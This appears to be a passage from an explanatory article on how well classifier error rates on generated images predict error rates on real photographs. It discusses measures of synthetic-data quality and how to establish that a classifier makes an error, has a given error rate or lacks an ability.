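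Odunlami and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. They also trained networks of 90 architectures in the normal way, on generated images alone, and measured each network's error rate on generated images and on photographs. For every generator, networks that made more errors on generated images tended to make more on photographs. For Qwen-Image, a straight line fitted to the error rates on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error rates on photographs.

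These findings are compatible, because a network can recognize a generated image by details that have nothing to do with whether it shows a bear. If every generated image had a faint mark in one corner, a detector could use it to identify them all, but a bear classifier might ignore it. Odunlami and colleagues also prove a guarantee for classifiers whose scores change slowly as the image changes. If the score is 3 for a generated image, the decision changes at 0, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then every image within a distance of 1.5 gets the same answer. When the true class also changes slowly enough, a correct answer on a generated image carries over to nearby photographs. The guarantee does not cover photographs far from every generated image.

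The correlation shows which networks make more errors, but not how many errors they make on photographs. If the real error rate were always 30% plus twice the generated one, the correlation would be perfect, and a generated error rate of 5% would mean a real one of 40%. The correlation also compares networks tested with the same generator. Across the generators in the study by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, high accuracy on generated images often went with low accuracy on photographs. And the 90 architectures ranged from simple networks to vision transformers, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain than it would be among a few good classifiers. Odunlami and colleagues still call error on generated data an unreliable proxy for real performance.

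Their networks were also trained on generated images, unlike most classifiers that someone would want to test. The similar rankings in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* are closer to the usual case because its classifiers were trained on real photographs.

### Four measures for a generated data set

No single number captures how well generated data can stand in for real data. Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, propose four measures. Quality compares a classifier trained only on generated data with one trained on real data, by dividing the first one's score on real test data by the second's. Utility compares the improvement from adding generated data to a real training set with the improvement from adding the same amount of real data. Similarity measures how thoroughly generated and real examples of each class mix among their nearest neighbours. Indistinguishability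 is

1 − 2|a − 0.5|

where a is the accuracy of a classifier that tries to tell real from generated examples. It is 1 if that classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

They applied the measures to three class-conditional VAEs, among other generators. On MNIST, the VAEs had a Quality of 0.96 to 0.97, meaning that a classifier trained on their digits classified real digits almost as well as one trained on real digits. Yet their Indistinguishability was 0.000. Here again, images that are easy to recognise as generated contained most of the information a classifier needs to tell the classes apart. On CIFAR-10, Quality fell to between 0.74 and 0.77.

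On CIFAR-10, the VAE had a higher Quality than one GAN (0.77 versus 0.67) but a much worse FID (375 versus 22, where lower is better).

Generated digits can score high on Quality and still make a poor test set, because typical examples can train a classifier but seldom reveal its errors. High Similarity can also mislead, because when Simionescu and Costa replaced more of the generated examples with copies of training examples, which make a weak test, Similarity rose and Utility fell. A tester would also need to measure how closely existing classifiers' error rates on generated images match their error rates on real ones.

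### An error, an error rate, or a missing ability

The easiest claim to support is that a classifier gets a particular image wrong. If it labels a generated picture of a fox in snow "wolf", a person only has to confirm that the picture shows a fox. To claim that the classifier has trouble with real foxes in snow, the tester also has to try it on photographs of them. If it recognises those, the mistake may come from something peculiar to the generated picture, such as its texture or, with a VAE, its blur.

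To estimate a classifier's error rate on generated images, a tester must draw the images at random, rather than pick ones the classifier got wrong, and estimate how many are mislabelled. Applying that rate to photographs also requires evidence that generated images and photographs are equally hard to classify, which means testing the classifier on some labelled photographs. But the tester can estimate the error rate from those photographs alone, without a generator. If the classifier gets 20 of 400 photographs wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

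Generated images are more useful where photographs are scarce. OOD-CV had only 24 photographs identified as foggy, and the classifier was right on 62.5% of them, with a standard error of about ten points. Snow had 273 photographs, so one could test several classifiers on both generated and real snow images and see how closely the error rates agree. If they agree well, results on generated fog become more credible, though the generator may still draw snow better than fog. Error rates for individual classes need the same comparison within each class.

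Showing that a classifier lacks an ability, such as recognising animals in heavy snow, takes more than a high error rate. The classifier should recognise the same animals in images from the same generator without snow. The unaltered images in *CNS-Bench* allow this check. People should be able to recognise the animals in the snowy versions. The failures should also recur with another generator and with photographs. Otherwise, the classifier may be reacting to the way one generator renders snow.

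A network that consistently fails on snowy images may still have usable information about the animal. Its earlier layers may detect the animal's shape while the final layer gives too much weight to the white background. To check this, one can retrain only the final layer on snowy images and test it on new ones. If accuracy rises sharply, the earlier layers already held most of the information. Otherwise, the information may be missing, or a single layer may be unable to extract it. ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-R after further training on generated images doesn't show whether the original network already had the information, because it may have learned new features from those images.
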